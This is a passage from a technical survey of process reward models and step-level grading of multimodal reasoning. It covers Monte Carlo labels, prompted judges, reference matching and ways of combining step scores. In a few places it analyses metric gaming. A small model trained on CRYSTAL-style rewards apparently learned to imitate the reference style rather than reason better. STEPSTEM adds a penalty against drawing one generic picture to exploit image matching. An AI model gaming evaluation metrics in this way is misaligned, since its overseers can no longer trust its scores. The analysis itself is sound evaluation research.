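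This correction raised agreement with human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%. The gain depended on which model wrote the continuations, ranging from 1.4 to 10 points with the larger of the two judges.

The second stage deals with the remaining label errors during training. Xie and colleagues train a verifier on the corrected labels and use it to score the training steps. Where a score differs from the label by more than a set amount, they replace the label with the score. They then retrain the verifier on the updated labels and repeat the process. On ProcessBench, a text-only test of finding mistakes in mathematics, a verifier trained on the raw labels had an average F1 of 30.4. Using the corrected labels raised this to 44.3, and repeated training raised it to 57.4, close to the 61.9 that GPT-4o scored when prompted to act as a judge.

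These large gains are somewhat surprising, since the second stage relies on the assumption that a strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise is left after the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with three labels in ten being wrong. Perhaps the remaining mistakes are scattered enough for a model to average them out, but mistakes that follow a pattern would remain. For example, a misreading that leads to the right answer without any self-correction contains nothing the judge would flag, and a verifier trained on many such cases will learn to pass them with confidence.

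Li and colleagues leave the labels alone and choose which solutions to train on. They score each solution as

BIS = [p(1 − p) + 0.05] × R,

where p is the share of its steps with a "+" and R is the average mc of those steps. The first factor favors solutions that mix right and wrong steps, and the second favors those whose "+" labels rest on many successes. A six-step solution with two "-" labels and an R of 0.5 scores 0.14. A solution in which every step has an mc of 1 scores only 0.05, because it contains no mistakes to learn from.

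The second factor has a good statistical justification. If all values of r were equally likely to begin with, a step with one success in 16 would have a 95% chance of a true success rate below a quarter. With eight successes, that chance would be about 1%.

A verifier trained from InternVL2.5-8B on the best-scoring tenth of the data reached an F1 of 65.46, compared with 62.86 for a random tenth and 65.12 for the full set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed a quarter of the data to match its full-data result. So most of the labels in v1.1 add little, and selecting solutions saves a lot of computation. The gain in accuracy is small, as the best subsets beat the full set by only a few tenths of a point.

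Li and colleagues also compared verifiers trained on different quarters of the data. The quarter with the most reliable "+" labels gave an F1 of 62.75, slightly worse than a random quarter at 63.37. The quarter with the lowest average mc, where lucky passes should be most common, gave the highest F1 of the three, at 64.18. It contains more than three times as many "-" labels as the random quarter. For these verifiers, having too few wrong steps to learn from seems to have been at least as harmful as unreliable labels.

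The results are less clear on the university-level part of the test set, which comes from MMMU. InternVL2.5-8B's scores rise and fall between 59.6 and 63.4 as the selected share of the data grows from 5% to 50%. The MMMU part has only 267 solutions, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

Other approaches keep the noisy labels and try to limit their effect. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a verifier to output a score μ for each step and a measure κ of how reliable that score is. It then subtracts half of σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)) from the score. A score of 0.8 falls to 0.70 when κ is 3 but only to 0.78 when κ is 99. This lowers less reliable scores more, but the verifier won't have learned to give a lower score to a misreading that always led to the right answer.

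Researchers can also compare two kinds of label and discard the cases where they disagree. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that this consensus filtering can make automatic labels more reliable, although they can still lag behind labels from people or from language-model judges. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier trained on filtered labels, scores 73.5 in the ProcessBench comparison by Xie and colleagues, well above their own verifier. It was also trained on more than ten times as much data, so its lead can't be attributed to filtering alone.

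### Labels that do not come from final answers

Human labels avoid the problem, and they may be cheaper than people assume. For VisualProcessBench, Wang and colleagues paid 13 people about $37 a day each for three days to label 26,950 steps. The total was about $1,443, or five cents a step. At the same rate, labeling the 2 million steps of VisualPRM400K would cost about $107,000 and take 2,900 person-days. But if a well-chosen tenth of the data is enough, as Li and colleagues found with one model, labeling the roughly 317,000 steps in their selection would cost about $17,000.

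These figures are probably too low for university-level work. Each annotator labelled about 690 steps a day, or one every 42 seconds over eight hours, and could skip questions they didn't understand. Someone checking a derivation in electronics or pharmacology would need more time and better pay. Working this fast may also have made the labels less accurate, even though the research team reviewed about a tenth of the solutions and sent faulty batches back.

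Inserting mistakes into correct solutions gives labels that are known from the start. Ai and colleagues used this method for about 26,000 of the roughly 173,000 labeled solutions in ProJudge-173k, a training set covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. They had GPT-4o add errors of known types to solutions of textbook-style problems, and they accept that these errors may differ from the ones models make on their own. The rest of the examples are nine models' solutions to school and competition problems, with each step marked by GPT-4o. Most of the labels therefore reflect GPT-4o's judgment, including the kinds of mistakes it tends to miss.

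Ai and colleagues train the model on two tasks, alternating between them at random. In the first, the model grades a solution directly. In the second, it is given the problem and the final answer, writes its own solution, and then uses that solution to help it grade. On the resistor question, the second task makes the model read the figure for itself before it grades someone else's reading. If it reads 6 Ω and 3 Ω, the mismatch is obvious, but if it also reads 4 Ω twice, its own solution will contain the same mistake and there will be no mismatch to notice.

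The table gives the share of steps that each model judged correctly on ProJudgeBench.

| Starting model | Before training | Direct grading only | With solve-then-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.6% | 83.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 11.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 34.7% | 81.9% | 83.7% |

The trained models gained 49 to 70 points, but their starting scores are a poor baseline. Since 21.6% of the steps are wrong, a judge that called every step correct would score 78.4%, and one that called every step wrong would score 21.6%. The 3B model started below both, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable verdict. The trained models score between three and six points higher than the judge that calls every step correct. None of them scores higher than GPT-4o, which scores 85.1%.

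Solving the problem first adds about one or two points overall. On competition problems from a source outside the training data, it adds 3.4 points for InternVL2.5-8B and 4.8 for the 7B model. Training also improved the recognition of misread figures. InternVL2.5-8B identified none of these errors before training and 31% after, while GPT-4o, its teacher model, identifies 9.6%. It is odd that the trained model does better than its teacher on these errors, and Ai and colleagues don't explain why.

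Training data can also include deliberate misreadings. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), a model describes the image, replaces a condition in a correct solution with a similar, easily confused one, and continues the solution from there. It marks the altered step and every later step as wrong. This method produced about 302,000 examples. Changing "6 Ω and 3 Ω" to "4 Ω and 4 Ω" would give that step the "-" that Monte Carlo labelling misses. The later step "the current is 12/2 = 6 A" would also get a "-", even though it is true, so a verifier trained this way learns to treat any step built on a misreading as wrong.

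*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses the misreadings of images that models make on their own. An open-weight model answers questions about images, and a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, checks each claim in the answer against the image. These checks become training data for a verifier called Perceval. The labels no longer depend on whether the final answer is right, but they can only be as accurate as the stronger model's reading of the image.

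A reference solution offers one more source of labels. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, compare the result of each step with the results in a reference solution, using rules for numbers, formulas and short texts. The matches must occur in the same order, and each reference result counts only once. The share of matched steps, S, then feeds into a reward for training the model that writes the solutions:

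reward = 0.10F + 0.25A + 0.75AS(1 + 0.15C).

F is 1 if the format is valid, A is 1 if the final answer is right, and C is 1 if the last step agrees with the stated answer. Each is otherwise 0. Because A multiplies the step term, matching steps add nothing when the answer is wrong.

If the reference lists the readings, the combined resistance and the current, the misread solution matches two results out of three and scores 0.93, compared with 1.21 for a full match. The method penalizes the misreading, but it penalizes a sound solution by another route more. A solver who reads the figure correctly and then adds the branch currents of 2 A and 4 A matches only the readings and the total, two results out of four, and scores 0.78. Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge that valid alternatives may get incomplete credit, and they describe the reward as agreement with a reference, not proof of sound reasoning.

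StructReward's references also depend on Monte Carlo labels, because they are built from the steps marked correct in VisualPRM400K-v1.1. If a reference contains a misreading that still led to the right answer, a model that reads the figure correctly will fail to match it.

Models trained with the full method gained 4.0 points of answer accuracy on average across four benchmarks and three model sizes. The training combined a reward for matching steps with exercises in judging solutions and finding inserted errors. The published comparisons remove the exercises one at a time but never remove the reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the reward.

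## Grading with a prompted judge or a reference solution

An evaluator with no labeled steps to train on can grade a reasoning chain with a prompted judge or with a program that compares its steps with those in a reference solution. Neither method uses Monte Carlo labels, which can mark a wrong step as correct when a completion from that step reaches the right answer by luck. But a judge can misread a figure the same way as the model it grades, and a program that compares sentences can match two that contain different numbers.

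### What a prompted judge receives and returns

A prompted judge receives instructions, the question, the image and the reasoning chain, and sometimes the correct answer or a reference solution. The instructions usually specify a fixed format for the verdicts, such as a number between 0 and 1 or a list with one mark per step, because a program has to read them.

The evaluator also has to choose between sending the whole chain in one call and sending one step per call. With one step per call, the prompt leaves out the later steps and the final answer, so they can't influence the mark. But an eight-step chain takes eight calls, each repeating the image and all the earlier steps. A single call takes less compute and lets the judge see when a later step corrects an earlier one, but the final answer can influence even the first mark. If the judge returns 19 marks for 20 steps, the evaluator also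 can't tell which step it skipped.

A judge that marks one step at a time also needs a rule for how to treat earlier steps. The simplest rule is to assume they are correct. Under this rule, the misreading is the only wrong step in the resistor solution.

### Three judges and their disagreement

*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with three judges. As the solver writes a solution, it proposes three candidates for each next step, and each judge scores every candidate from 0 to 1. The visual judge checks whether the image supports the step, the logical judge checks whether it follows from earlier steps, and the contextual judge checks whether it stays on the question. All three judges are copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different instructions, and each scores without access to the others' scores.

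A formula then pulls the scores toward one another. If rᵢ is a judge's raw score and mᵢ is the mean of the other two judges' adjusted scores, the judge's own adjusted score is

sᵢ = (mᵢ + λᵢrᵢ) / (1 + λᵢ).

The weight λᵢ sets how closely the judge keeps to its own score. It is 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. The three equations have a single solution, which a program can calculate directly, so there is no actual negotiation between the judges.

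A candidate passes if the mean of its adjusted scores is above 0.6 and their average distance from that mean, called the dispersion, is below 0.1. The solver continues from the passing candidate with the highest mean. If none passes, which happens at about 15% of steps, it continues from the one whose mean minus dispersion is highest.

Suppose the candidate is "both resistors are 4 Ω". The visual judge reads the figure correctly and gives it 0.3, while the other two find no error and each give it 0.9. The raw average is 0.70, which would pass. The adjusted scores are 0.48, 0.76 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.66 and a dispersion of 0.12, so the candidate fails. Three scores of 0.7, with the same raw average but no dispersion, would pass.

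The weights make low scores from the visual judge count for more. If the other two judges give a step the same score, the visual judge can block it by scoring it 0.50 lower. The logical judge needs a gap of 0.55 and the contextual judge a gap of 0.60. The adjustment also changes the mean score unless the weights are equal, although Sinha and colleagues state that it leaves the mean unchanged. In the resistor case the mean falls from 0.70 to 0.66, so the visual judge can also block a step by lowering the mean.

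The method raised the solver's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 66.31% to 70.15%, with gains of 1.6 to 6 points per benchmark. Choosing the candidate with the highest plain average of the same scores reached 68.70%. More than half of the gain therefore comes from having three judges, and the rest from how the method handles their disagreement. Five trained critics all averaged below the unaided solver, but these did not include VisualPRM or BMMR-Verifier.

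These gains are in final answers, so they don't show that the judges mark steps correctly. The nearest evidence is a test of whether dispersion predicts a wrong final answer. A candidate from a chain that ended wrong has higher dispersion than one from a chain that ended right about 65% of the time. That is better than the 57 or 58% for the plain variance of the raw scores, but far too weak to decide whether a step is wrong. The test would also count the resistor misreading as a success, since the chain ends at 6 A.

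One result is hard to reconcile with the procedure. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, lowering the pass mark for the mean from 0.6 to almost zero raised accuracy from 59.02% to 68.71%. But the lower pass mark can change the choice only at steps where no candidate had passed before, which make up about 12% of steps on that benchmark. Sinha and colleagues say that such steps occur in 10 to 20% of questions. Even at 20%, the change would have to correct nearly every affected question that the method had got wrong to produce this gain.

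The shared model is a bigger worry for anyone using the method for grading. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B misreads a resistor while solving a problem, it may well misread it again as the visual judge. All three scores are then high, with no dispersion, and the step passes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the judges are confidently wrong, and leave measuring how often that happens to later work. A visual judge from a different model family would probably share fewer of the solver's mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues tested solvers from other families, the same three judges still raised accuracy on 3DSRBench by 2.5 to 4 points.

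When three judges each evaluate three candidates, each step requires nine judgments. Each judgment takes only 1 to 5 output tokens, compared with 50 to 200 for writing a step, but answering a question takes 3.8 times as long if the calls run one after another. Grading a finished chain would take only three judgments per step, because each step has just one candidate.

### Should the judge see the correct answer?

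The judges in VERDICT have to work without the correct answer, because the solver is still looking for it. An evaluator grading finished responses usually has the answer and can give it to the judge. There is good reason to do so on university-level questions, because a judge that can't solve an electronics problem may not notice a wrong step in it. Even human annotators often work with a reference solution.

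A judge that sees the reference answer may work backward from it and mark steps by whether they lead there. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report relevant figures in *OmniOPSD*, for which they trained a model to recognize emotions in video and tested it on 6,500 questions about video clips. GPT-4o saw the reference label while marking each step of each response as correct or incorrect.

Excluding the final prediction itself, GPT-4o marked an average of 94.1% of the reasoning steps correct when it judged the prediction correct and 35.3% when it judged the prediction incorrect. In 39% of the responses with a wrong prediction, it marked every reasoning step wrong.

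Some gap is natural because bad reasoning leads to wrong answers, but this one is suspiciously large. The responses average between five and six reasoning steps, and it would be odd for so many responses to contain no true statement about the speaker's face, voice or words. In ProJudgeBench, the science and mathematics test set, human annotators seem to have marked only about a third of the steps wrong in solutions with at least one mistake.

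The gap also varies with how wrong the prediction is. When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4o marked 16.3% of the steps correct in sentiment analysis and 62.1% in questions with several correct emotions, where a wrong prediction often includes some of the right ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the step score depends partly on whether the reasoning agrees with the reference label and partly on whether it fits the evidence in the clip. This seems right, although the figures can't separate the two effects.

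Knowing the correct answer probably biases a judge less in physics than in emotion recognition. "The speaker's smile is sarcastic" is an interpretation, and a judge that knows the label will favor the interpretation that matches it. A physics step such as "18/9 = 2" is true whatever the final answer is. University questions contain both kinds of step, and reading a tissue sample or a painting is closer to interpreting a smile.

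How much of the reference the judge sees also matters. A judge given only the final answer, 6 A, may be more likely to pass the misread resistor chain, whereas a full reference solution exposes the misreading. To limit the influence of the final answer, an evaluator can give the judge the reference readings and intermediate results but leave out the last line.

An evaluator can check how the reference answer influences the judge by grading a sample of chains twice, with the answer and without it, and having a person settle the steps whose marks change. If the answer mostly helps the judge follow the material, the person will side with the marks made with the answer. If the judge is instead marking steps by whether the solution's final answer matches the reference, many sound steps in wrong solutions will change from correct to incorrect, and some bad steps in right solutions will change from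 incorrect to correct.

### Matching steps to a reference: CRYSTAL

A program can also compare steps with a reference without a judge. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) does this in CRYSTAL, a set of 6,372 questions with images. Most come from competition mathematics and school science, and the rest involve everyday photographs, fine visual details and plots.

The reference steps come mainly from models. Four open-weight models receive the question, the image and the correct answer, and each lists the steps that justify the answer. A program converts every step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups steps whose vectors are similar. It keeps the most typical step from each group and puts them in order. In one example, 48 proposed steps were reduced to 8. A fifth model then checks the list for logic, order and agreement with the image and the answer,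 and a trained annotator checks it again. Fewer than 5% of the questions had to be processed a second time. The finished references average 11.6 steps.

Because the four models start from the correct answer, they may justify it without showing how someone could find it. The annotator's check should remove false claims, but it would pass a list of true statements that merely support the answer. As Barrios and Jin describe the grouping, a step that only one model wrote forms its own group and stays in the reference. The reference therefore tends to include everything any of the models mentioned, which is more than a solver needs to write.

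To grade a response, a program calculates the cosine similarity between each of its steps and each reference step. This number is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Pairs that score at least 0.35 can match, and each step can belong to only one pair. With P predicted steps, R reference steps and M matches,

precision = M/P, recall = M/R, Match F1 = 2M/(P + R).

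Suppose a model writes five steps, and all five match steps in an 11-step reference solution. Precision is 1, recall is 5/11 ≈ 0.45, and Match F1 is 10/16 ≈ 0.63.

A second score, Ordered Match F1, lowers this result if the steps come in a different order from the reference. The program finds the longest run of matched steps that keeps the reference order, skipping others where necessary, and divides its length by M. If this ratio is L,

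Ordered Match F1 = Match F1 × (0.7 + 0.3L).

If two neighboring steps out of the five are swapped, L is 4/5 and the score falls from 0.63 to 0.59. Reversing all five steps lowers it only to 0.48. A mild penalty is appropriate because the order of steps is often arbitrary. For example, a model can correctly read the 3 Ω resistor before the 6 Ω one, but its score would still drop if the reference listed them in the opposite order.

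### How much a match is worth

The score depends on counts of steps and matches, so it can rank solutions in an order that has little to do with their quality. The table shows four possible solutions to a question with 11 reference steps.

| Solution | Steps written | Matches | Precision | Recall | Match F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Short, with a misreading that still matches | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
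| Long, with three steps that match nothing | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Correct, by a route the reference doesn't contain | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The misreading in the second row is the most serious problem. "Both resistors are 4 Ω" and "the resistors are 6 Ω and 3 Ω" are about the same thing in nearly the same words, so their similarity is very likely well above 0.35. The results strongly suggest that wrong steps often match. LLaVA-v1.6-7B, an open-weight model, answered only 24.66% of the questions correctly, yet 96.1% of its steps matched a reference step. A model can make mostly true observations and still answer three in four questions wrong, but a precision of 96% is hard to believe as a measure of correctness.

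A human check supports the same conclusion. Barrios and Jin had an annotator decide whether 100 pairs of steps meant the same thing. The program had matched 53 of the pairs, and the annotator rejected 16 of those matches (30%). The annotator agreed with the program on all 47 pairs below its matching threshold, so the program missed no true matches in this sample. Barrios and Jin present this agreement as evidence that unrelated steps never match, but the program can't match pairs below its threshold, so false matches can only occur above it, where the annotator found all 16.

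They argue that the error rate should be lower in normal use because the sample deliberately included many borderline pairs. This is plausible because the program pairs the most similar steps first. Still, 15 of the 16 false matches had similarities between 0.35 and 0.70, and the check involved one annotator and responses from three models.

They also defend their method by showing that the ranking of the models is stable. It stayed the same in all 20 combinations of four ways of turning steps into vectors and five thresholds from 0.30 to 0.50, so it isn't an accident of choosing 0.35. This doesn't address the misreading, because four similar programs that all give too little weight to numbers would also give matching results.

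Short solutions lose recall even when nothing important is missing. Barrios and Jin reply that high recall is possible, since Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.765. It did so by writing 17.1 steps per question, more than any other model they tested. The instructions also put short solutions at a disadvantage. In a printed prompt, the models that wrote the references were told that 15 to 20 items is typical. The tested models were told to give enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler", so a model that follows this instruction well will tend to score worse.

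The tested models are also instructed to analyze the image silently and not to reveal their internal reasoning. CRYSTAL therefore grades a list of supporting facts that the model gives with its answer, and these may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

A training experiment gives the best evidence that the score rewards the style of the references. Barrios and Jin trained InternVL3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with a reward that combined correct answers with a simpler version of step matching. The training references came from the same four models. InternVL3.5-4B's Match F1 rose from 0.432 to 0.833, higher than any of the 20 models in the main comparison, including GPT-5-mini at 0.773. The number of steps it wrote rose from 3.75 to 9.49. Its accuracy also rose, from 37.61% to 45.76%, but remained below GPT-5-mini's 55.59%. The small model seems much more likely to have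 learned what a CRYSTAL reference looks like than to have learned to reason better than GPT-5-mini.

Barrios and Jin list valid routes missing from the reference as a limitation. The low threshold softens the penalty, because "12/6 = 2 A flows through the first resistor" may resemble "the current is 12/2 = 6 A" closely enough to match. But the low threshold also lets the misreading through. Raising it would catch more wrong numbers and also reject more correct alternatives, so no single setting can fix both faults.

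### STEPSTEM: several references and visual steps

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces STEPSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems, mostly in engineering and physics. Eight experts prepared the solutions, and a language model was used only to divide them into steps. Where a problem has more than one valid solution, the experts added up to two more references. Each response is scored against the reference it fits best.

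One problem, for example, is to find the angular momentum of two rotating masses. One reference solution calculates it for each mass separately, and the other uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4 used the first method and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second, and both got credit. With a single reference, one of them would have lost marks for a correct solution. However, only 72 of the 283 problems have a second reference and 14 have a third, so on most problems a correct solution could still lose marks if there is a valid method that the reference doesn't use.

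The score has a local part, which compares individual steps, and a global part, which looks at the whole chain. For the local part, a table has a row for each written reference step and a column for each written step in the response. Each cell holds a similarity score, based on how strongly a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, links the words of the two steps. A dynamic programming algorithm then finds the best set of matches. It may skip steps, but the matched steps must appear in the same order in both solutions. The local text score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, so an omitted step doesn't lower it directly.

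The references also contain visual steps, such as an intermediate diagram or a plot. Experts drew boxes around the important parts of each reference image. A program compares the boxed regions with patches of the images the model drew, and takes the most similar patch for each reference step. A model could exploit this by drawing one generic picture that partly resembles everything, so the score falls when the same picture is the best match for several steps. The penalty is about 13% for three steps. The local score, S, is the average of the text and image scores, weighted by the number of reference steps of each kind.

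For the global part, Qwen3.5-9B acts as a prompted judge. It receives the whole chain and a list of key points from the reference, and it returns a yes or no for each point. The share of points covered is the global score, G. The fused score combines the two:

fused = √((S² + G²)/2).

The local score, which measures similarity between steps, is again a poor guide to whether the steps are correct. The judge's global score seems to provide most of the useful information. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a model that can draw, the local text score averaged 60.5 when the answer was right and 58.3 when it was wrong, while the global text score averaged 88.3 and 62.1. For GPT-5.4 paired with an image generator, the gap was 8.5 points on the local score and 18.4 on the global score.

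The larger global gap calls for some caution because the judge's input includes both the reference points and the response's final answer. If a reference point states the final result, a response with a wrong answer automatically loses that point. Qwen3.5-9B also decides whether written final answers are correct, so a mistake about equivalent formulas could lower both a response's accuracy and its global score.

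The treatment of visual steps causes the strangest results. A model that can write but not draw gets zero for every visual step, and these make up about 45% of the reference steps. Even a perfect written solution would score only about 55 out of 100 on a typical problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 38.29% of the 269 problems with written answers, which tied for the best result, and had a fused score of 38.13. Janus-Pro, a small model that can draw, correctly answered only one of the 269 but had a higher fused score of 40.99.

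*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* treats these zeros as a limitation of text-only models, arguing that some reasoning has to take visual form. That is fair for the 14 problems whose answer is a drawing, but on the others, failing to produce a diagram doesn't show that a model failed to understand one. A solver who sees that two resistors are in parallel and writes "18/9 = 2 Ω" does not need to redraw the circuit with a single resistor. The separate text scores are a better guide to these models' reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead on them, with 66.1 against 24.2 on the local score and 71.5 against 38.7 on the global score.

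*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* also compares the fused score with grades from three experts. For responses from four models to 20 problems, the experts counted how many reference steps each response covered correctly, in order, before the first gap. The paper reports good qualitative agreement, with the automatic scores rising and falling roughly as the experts' scores did. This partly supports using the fused score to measure how far a solution gets. But the experts scored whole solutions, so their agreement doesn't show that the program matches the right steps or detects a wrong number in a step.

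## Turning step scores into one score for a solution

A process-based verifier scores each step of a solution, but choosing between two solutions or rewarding a model during training requires a single score per solution. The rule for combining the step scores can change which solution ranks higher.

### Five simple rules

Suppose a verifier scores the five steps of one solution 0.95, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and every step of a second solution 0.75.

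| Rule | First solution | Second solution | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.75 | Good steps can make up for a bad one |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.75 | A solution is only as good as its worst step |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.24 | Each score is the probability that the step is correct, given correct earlier steps |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.75 | The last score already covers everything before it |
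| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.75 | One good step is enough |

If the third step of the first solution is a fatal error, such as a misread resistor, the mean still ranks that flawed solution first, while the minimum and the product rank the second solution higher. But if the third step is sound and scored low only because the verifier misjudged some unusual notation, the minimum and the product reject a good solution because of one mistaken score.

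The number of steps also affects a solution's score. Adding five trivial steps that each score 0.95 to the first solution raises its mean from 0.77 to 0.86. The product instead falls as steps are added, from 0.59 for five steps at 0.9 to 0.12 for twenty. The minimum also tends to fall as solutions get longer. If a verifier wrongly gives a low score to 5% of sound steps, the chance of at least one low score is 23% for a sound five-step solution and 64% for a sound twenty-step one. Dividing the same text into more steps can therefore change its score.

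The rule for combining step scores should depend on what they measure. Multiplying them makes sense if each score describes a single step. A verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels instead estimates whether the solution so far can still reach the right answer. That estimate already reflects the earlier steps, so multiplying counts an early weakness several times. In theory the last score is then enough, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 means that the solver recovered. But the last score is a single noisy estimate, and using it alone makes the PRM close to an ORM.

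Wang and colleagues tested three of the rules with VisualPRM, their verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels. InternVL2.5-8B wrote eight solutions to each question, and they used the answer from the solution with the highest combined score. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 41.1% with the mean, 40.4% with the minimum and 35.9% with the maximum, compared with 32.8% for a single solution. They did not test the product or the last step's score.

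They say the maximum did poorly because most solutions contain a step near the beginning that scores close to 1, so the highest score is little help in telling which solution is better. They attribute the mean's success to its use of several scores, which works like an ensemble. The mean beat the minimum by a small margin in all three versions of the verifier that they tested, at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 points.

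This evidence supports using the mean to choose among solutions, but deciding whether one solution is sound is a different task. An evaluator can't tell from a mean of 0.77 whether a chain contains a wrong step. If the step scores are accurate enough, the minimum reveals a wrong step because it falls below a threshold whenever any step's score does. The minimum is therefore the more natural rule for finding flawed chains with right answers, although it will also flag chains in which the model corrected its own mistake.

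### Weighting steps by their place in the reasoning

All five rules treat a solution as a list of steps, but *RPTS* (Wang and Zang, 2026) arranges it as a tree. The leaves are pieces of evidence from the image or the text, and every other node is a step that draws a conclusion from the nodes below it. GPT-4 rewrites the model's response so that each step states its premises and conclusion.

The height h of a step is the number of links on the longest path from it down to a leaf. A step that uses only raw evidence has height 1, and a step that builds on it has height 2. Each step score s then gets a weight w, and the Reasoning Process Tree Score (RPTS) is the weighted average:

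w = λ^|h_f − h|, RPTS = Σws / Σw.

The evaluator picks h_f, the height to focus on, and λ, which sets how fast the weights shrink with distance from that height. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain mean, while λ = 0 counts only the steps at the chosen height.

Wang and Zang set h_f to 1 and λ to 0.9, so the steps closest to the evidence count most. They chose λ to keep every weight above 0.5 in trees up to seven levels high, which makes the score behave much like a mean. In the resistor solution, the readings have height 1, the combined resistance height 2 and the current height 3. If the misreading scores 0.2 and the other two steps score 1, RPTS is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.81)/2.71 = 0.70, against a mean of 0.73. The tree is more useful for locating a fault. With λ = 0 and h_f set to each height in turn, the score is 0.2 at height 1 and 1 at the other two heights, which shows that the fault is in the readings.

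The later steps can score 1 because a language model grades each step using only that step's premises and conclusion. If the grade is below 0.5, the model grades the step again with all the text clues and earlier conclusions as premises. The second grade is reduced by a fifth as a penalty for citing the wrong premises, and the step receives the higher of the two grades.

For steps read directly from the image, a program instead scores how similar their meaning is to a reference conclusion, so the misreading might get much more than 0.2. CRYSTAL's step matching has the same weakness.

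The tree score can rank models differently than answer accuracy does. On the 390 English-language problems that Wang and Zang wrote, Llama-3.2-90B answered 79% correctly and InternVL2-76B answered 73% correctly, but their tree scores (RPTS) were 0.67 and 0.79, respectively.

### Allowing for the verifier's doubt

A step score of 0.8 may reflect strong evidence or something closer to a guess, and the simple rules treat the two alike. Three methods published in 2026 are designed to distinguish these cases.

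BetaPRM, the method in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026), uses Monte Carlo labels to train the verifier to predict a distribution of plausible success rates for each step. If 8 of 16 continuations succeed, ordinary training on success rates uses 0.5 as the exact target, although another 16 continuations might well have given 6 or 10 successes. BetaPRM's training instead favors distributions that make the observed count likely. The step score μ is the mean of the predicted distribution, and the reliability measure κ is high when the distribution is narrow. The adjusted score is s = μ − λσ, where σ is the distribution's standard deviation and λ is 0.5.

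If every step in one solution has μ = 0.85 and κ = 3, then σ is 0.18 and the adjusted mean is 0.76. If every step in another has μ = 0.82 and κ = 99, then σ is 0.04 and the adjusted mean is 0.80. The second solution therefore ranks higher after the adjustment, although its plain mean is lower.

The adjustment can only lower a score, so it guards against overrated steps but does not correct underrated ones. For example, if κ is 3, a sound step that the verifier wrongly scored at 0.2 drops to 0.1. Doubt about a low score therefore counts against the solution as much as doubt about a high one.

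The adjusted score can save computation. The solver starts with four solutions and stops if the best one leads by more than the uncertainty in the scores. Otherwise it writes more, up to 16, restarting a promising rival from just before a weak or uncertain step. With a verifier built on InternVL2.5-8B, this method used 17 to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy rose by a little over one point on each of four benchmarks.

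The main reported gains in accuracy come from a related rule, which takes the mean of μ and subtracts a penalty proportional to the share of steps whose σ exceeds a threshold. When choosing among 16 solutions, BetaPRM beat an ordinary PRM by an average of 1.29 to 3.37 points, depending on which of four models the verifier was built on. The penalty and threshold were chosen from a small grid of settings, so the gains may be slightly overstated if the test questions influenced the choice.

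*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) adds another reason for doubt. Monte Carlo labels record how often one particular model finishes a solution correctly from a given point, and a weaker model will succeed less often from the same point. When the paper tested a verifier against continuations from a 2-billion-parameter model, the verifier's scores were too high on average.

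Its method, BayesianPRM, attaches 20 small scoring heads to one language model. A further network estimates how reliable each head is for the step in question and sets the heads' weights accordingly. The method then shifts the weights toward the more pessimistic heads:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−r/β),

where r is the head's score and β is 0.05. Suppose three equally weighted heads score a step 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their plain average is 0.80. The shift multiplies their weights in the ratio 0.02 : 0.14 : 1, which brings the score down to 0.71. If all three heads had said 0.8, the score would have stayed at 0.80.

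With β this small, the rule comes close to taking the minimum across heads. If 19 equally weighted heads give 0.9 and one gives 0.5, the combined score is 0.50. The result therefore depends heavily on the network that sets the initial weights, which has to give very little weight to unreliable heads that give low scores. The method then averages the step scores to get the solution's score.

When choosing among 16 solutions generated by InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM had an average accuracy of 56.50%, compared with 55.65% for BetaPRM and 54.96% for an ordinary PRM. A plain average of the heads reached 55.35%. Removing either the reliability weights or the shift toward pessimism lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. These differences are small, since results on a single benchmark typically varied by about 0.5 to 1 point between training runs, but BayesianPRM also had the best average when Qwen3-VL-8B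 generated the solutions.

Chan and colleagues model doubt about a prompted judge. Their judge gives a whole solution one score for each of nine error types, and it is better at recognizing some types than others. Their method, BR2-PRM, first runs the judge on solutions with known errors and counts how often it gives each score when an error is present and when it is absent. For a new solution, Bayes' rule converts each score s into a probability:

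P(no error | s) = P(s | no error)(1 − π) / [P(s | no error)(1 − π) + P(s | error)π],

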